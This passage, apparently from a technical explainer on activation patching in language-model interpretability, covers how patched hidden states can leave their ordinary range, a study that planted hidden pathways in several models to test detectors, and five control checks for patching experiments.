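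A patch that combines coordinates from two ordinary states can produce a state outside the ordinary range. Suppose ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes aligned with the axes are the only convex shapes for which this cannot happen.

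The argument also applies to whole-state patches if we treat the states at all token positions in a layer as one long vector. A patch at one position replaces one block of that vector, so it can produce an unusual combination of states that are each ordinary on their own.

A patch can move a hidden state outside its ordinary range without harm if the change doesn't affect later computation, or if, for example, only the sign of a reading matters and the patch changes only its size. Harmful patches activate a hidden pathway, meaning computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the answer.

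Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that chooses class A if the values of three hidden units add up to more than zero. They take two ordinary states from each class and add the average difference between the classes to both B states:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
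| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches switch the answer to A. The first uses unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary state, while the second uses unit 1, as the first A state does.

They suggest moving a patched state to the nearest point between ordinary A states and checking whether the effect remains. Here the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from leaving the distribution. But for both patched states, the nearest point is midway between the two A states, where the total is 0. The check would therefore also reject the second patch, even though that patch used only an ordinary unit.

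A patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patched state still gives class A in most contexts, but when a separate context value is 0.9, it gives a third class, C, which no unpatched state would produce in that context. Testing a patch in only one context could miss this.

Grant and colleagues also added a training penalty to DAS that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They note that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller. They leave open how to identify the harmful cases.

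### Planted pathways as a test

In a real model, researchers do not know which successful patches used the model's normal computation. Liu and Chen created cases where this was known by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, September 2026). The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she".

1. Liu and Chen chose a direction in the input to a later feed-forward part and found its highest reading on any benchmark prompt.
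2. They added a unit that stays at zero until the reading is slightly above that maximum, so it is inactive on every benchmark prompt. Each modified model had 24 such units.
3. After a successful intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

In three versions, the pathway used new units or pushed existing neurons outside their usual ranges. The fourth version spread the pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed within range, so only their combination was unusual.

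Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), records the range that covers 99.8% of each later neuron's values on ordinary prompts with the same answer. It then repeats the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range:

HPC = loss of logit difference / typical logit difference on ordinary prompts

For example, if the patched logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0 and the typical value is 3.0, HPC is 1. A second version first moves the neurons' combined activity closer to nearby ordinary examples. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across models and tasks for detecting wrong-mechanism successes among all successful interventions:

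| Measure | Unusual single neurons | Unusual combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from patched state to nearest ordinary state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| HPC with adjustment towards ordinary combinations | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Distance is a poor guide to whether a patch used the model's normal computation. Many of its scores are below 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. This may be partly due to the design, because the planted units respond just beyond the normal range and a small push can change an answer. Hidden pathways that arise naturally may not behave this way.

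The test's design also partly guarantees HPC's high scores in the middle column, because forcing neurons back into range nearly switches the planted units off, so Liu and Chen call those versions a sanity check. The last column is more informative, and HPC is unreliable there. On the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, neither version was reliably better than chance.

The results also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

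DAS often found the planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes in the three versions with unusual single neurons depended mainly on these pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but the success rate also fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the answer, the penalty no longer solved the problem.

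In the unmodified models, HPC exceeded 1 in at most 0.8% of successes for standard interventions, and in none for whole-state patches. The main exception was a restricted DAS search at the final token of Qwen2.5-7B. When the search excluded the leading direction of variation, HPC exceeded 1 in 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task. These may be natural examples of the problem, but without planted pathways there is no ground truth to confirm that.

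The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that involve unusual single neurons. In the modified models, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism through unusual single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through unusual combinations. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway through attention or another position.

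### How layer, position and format can confound a patch

A patch is most likely to fit its surroundings when both prompts have the same length and format and the state stays at the same layer and index. Changing any of these can make the inserted state inconsistent with the rest of the run:

| Copied state | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|
| Layer 10 into layer 20 | The state lacks what layers 11 to 20 would have added |
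| Layer 20 into layer 10 | Layers 11 to 20 process a state that already contains their output |
| Index 16 into index 11 | The state reflects five tokens that are not in the other prompt |
| First token into a later position | The state may contain very large values that are normal only at the start |
| Chat template into raw text | The state of a template symbol replaces that of an ordinary word |

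If vectors grow by 4.5% per layer, a state from layer 10 is about 64% as long as one at layer 20. If it is patched in at layer 20, the outputs of later layers would change its direction more than usual. Rescaling the state corrects its length but does not add the outputs of the layers it skipped.

When the test state goes into the plain Colosseum prompt, later layers combine it with ten earlier states that contain no information about a test. Any change in the output could come from the information about testing or from this inconsistency.

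A control patch from the lunch prompt has the same mismatch. Patching between the test and list prompts avoids it, because both final tokens are at index 16.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two runs of the same prompt, one that gave a correct answer and one that gave a false one. It copies a state between them at the same layer and generation step, so the layer, token position and prompt wording all match, although the tokens already generated can differ.

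### Five checks, in order

The first check is how far the patched state is from ordinary states at the same layer and role, in prompts of the same format. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, flags patched states with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. Whether 2 is large depends on the number of directions measured. With k independent directions, each scaled to a variance of 1, an ordinary state is about √k from the average, which is 2 for four directions and 64 for 4,096. The library also treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is large, but a patch that uses the normal mechanism can have a large effect too.

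The similarity between patched and original states is easier to interpret against percentiles of natural variation than against a fixed threshold. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions in Gemma 3 kept cosine similarity with the original states above 0.99, and calls this well within the natural range. But the 5th percentile of natural similarities was 0.997, so 0.992 would be unusually low. Better evidence from the study is that interventions at other positions moved the states about as far without having the same effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effect, although the intervention could still have worked through a hidden pathway specific to one position.

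A whole-state patch inserts a hidden state taken from an ordinary run of the model, so the researcher should measure distance from ordinary states in the layers after the patch. Given Liu and Chen's results, a small distance cannot show that the patch used the normal mechanism.

The next three checks replace the source of the patch. The table extends the invented example of patching the final token at layer 20 of the Louvre prompt, where the logit difference is −2.0 without a patch:

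| State inserted | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the Colosseum prompt | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| From a prompt about the Parthenon | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Louvre state plus a random vector | −1.8 | 0.04 |
| From a paraphrase of the Louvre prompt | −1.9 | 0.02 |

The second check patches in a state from an unrelated prompt to test whether any other state would have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends this check. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* runs separate tests of whether any correct-looking state is enough and whether any change at all is enough. Here, the Parthenon state accounts for 0.40, so only the other 0.30 is specific to the Colosseum state.

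The third check uses a random vector, whose length must be chosen carefully. Suppose the states are 100 long and the Colosseum and Louvre states are 10 apart. Replacing the Louvre state with a random vector of length 100 moves it by about 141, or 14 times as far as the real patch. The damage from such a large move is little evidence about the real patch. Adding a random vector of length 10 to the Louvre state moves it as far as the real patch does, as in the table. This control is still lenient, because random directions often have less effect than the directions along which real states vary. Reporting both versions shows how much the result depends on the choice between them.

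Fourth, a patch between paraphrases should leave the answer unchanged. "Finish the sentence. The Louvre is in the city of" differs from the original by one word and has the same number of tokens. If patching in its state had an effect of 0.30, wording changes could explain much of the result. Paraphrases also provide a baseline for patches that cross formats or positions. If the main patch copies a state from a chat template into raw text, the researcher should do the same with two Louvre prompts. Because the landmark is the same in both, any effect comes from the mismatch or the wording.

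The fifth check is to repeat the experiment with new wording. The researcher keeps the layer, the token position and any learned direction the same, then tests new landmarks in sentences such as "Tourists who visit the Colosseum fly to". Success would make it less likely that the result depends on the original template, but it would not rule out a hidden pathway, since the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 also worked on new names and templates. A patch along a learned direction therefore also needs to be compared with a patch of the whole vector, and with a patch along the same direction after removing the part that has no effect on later computation.
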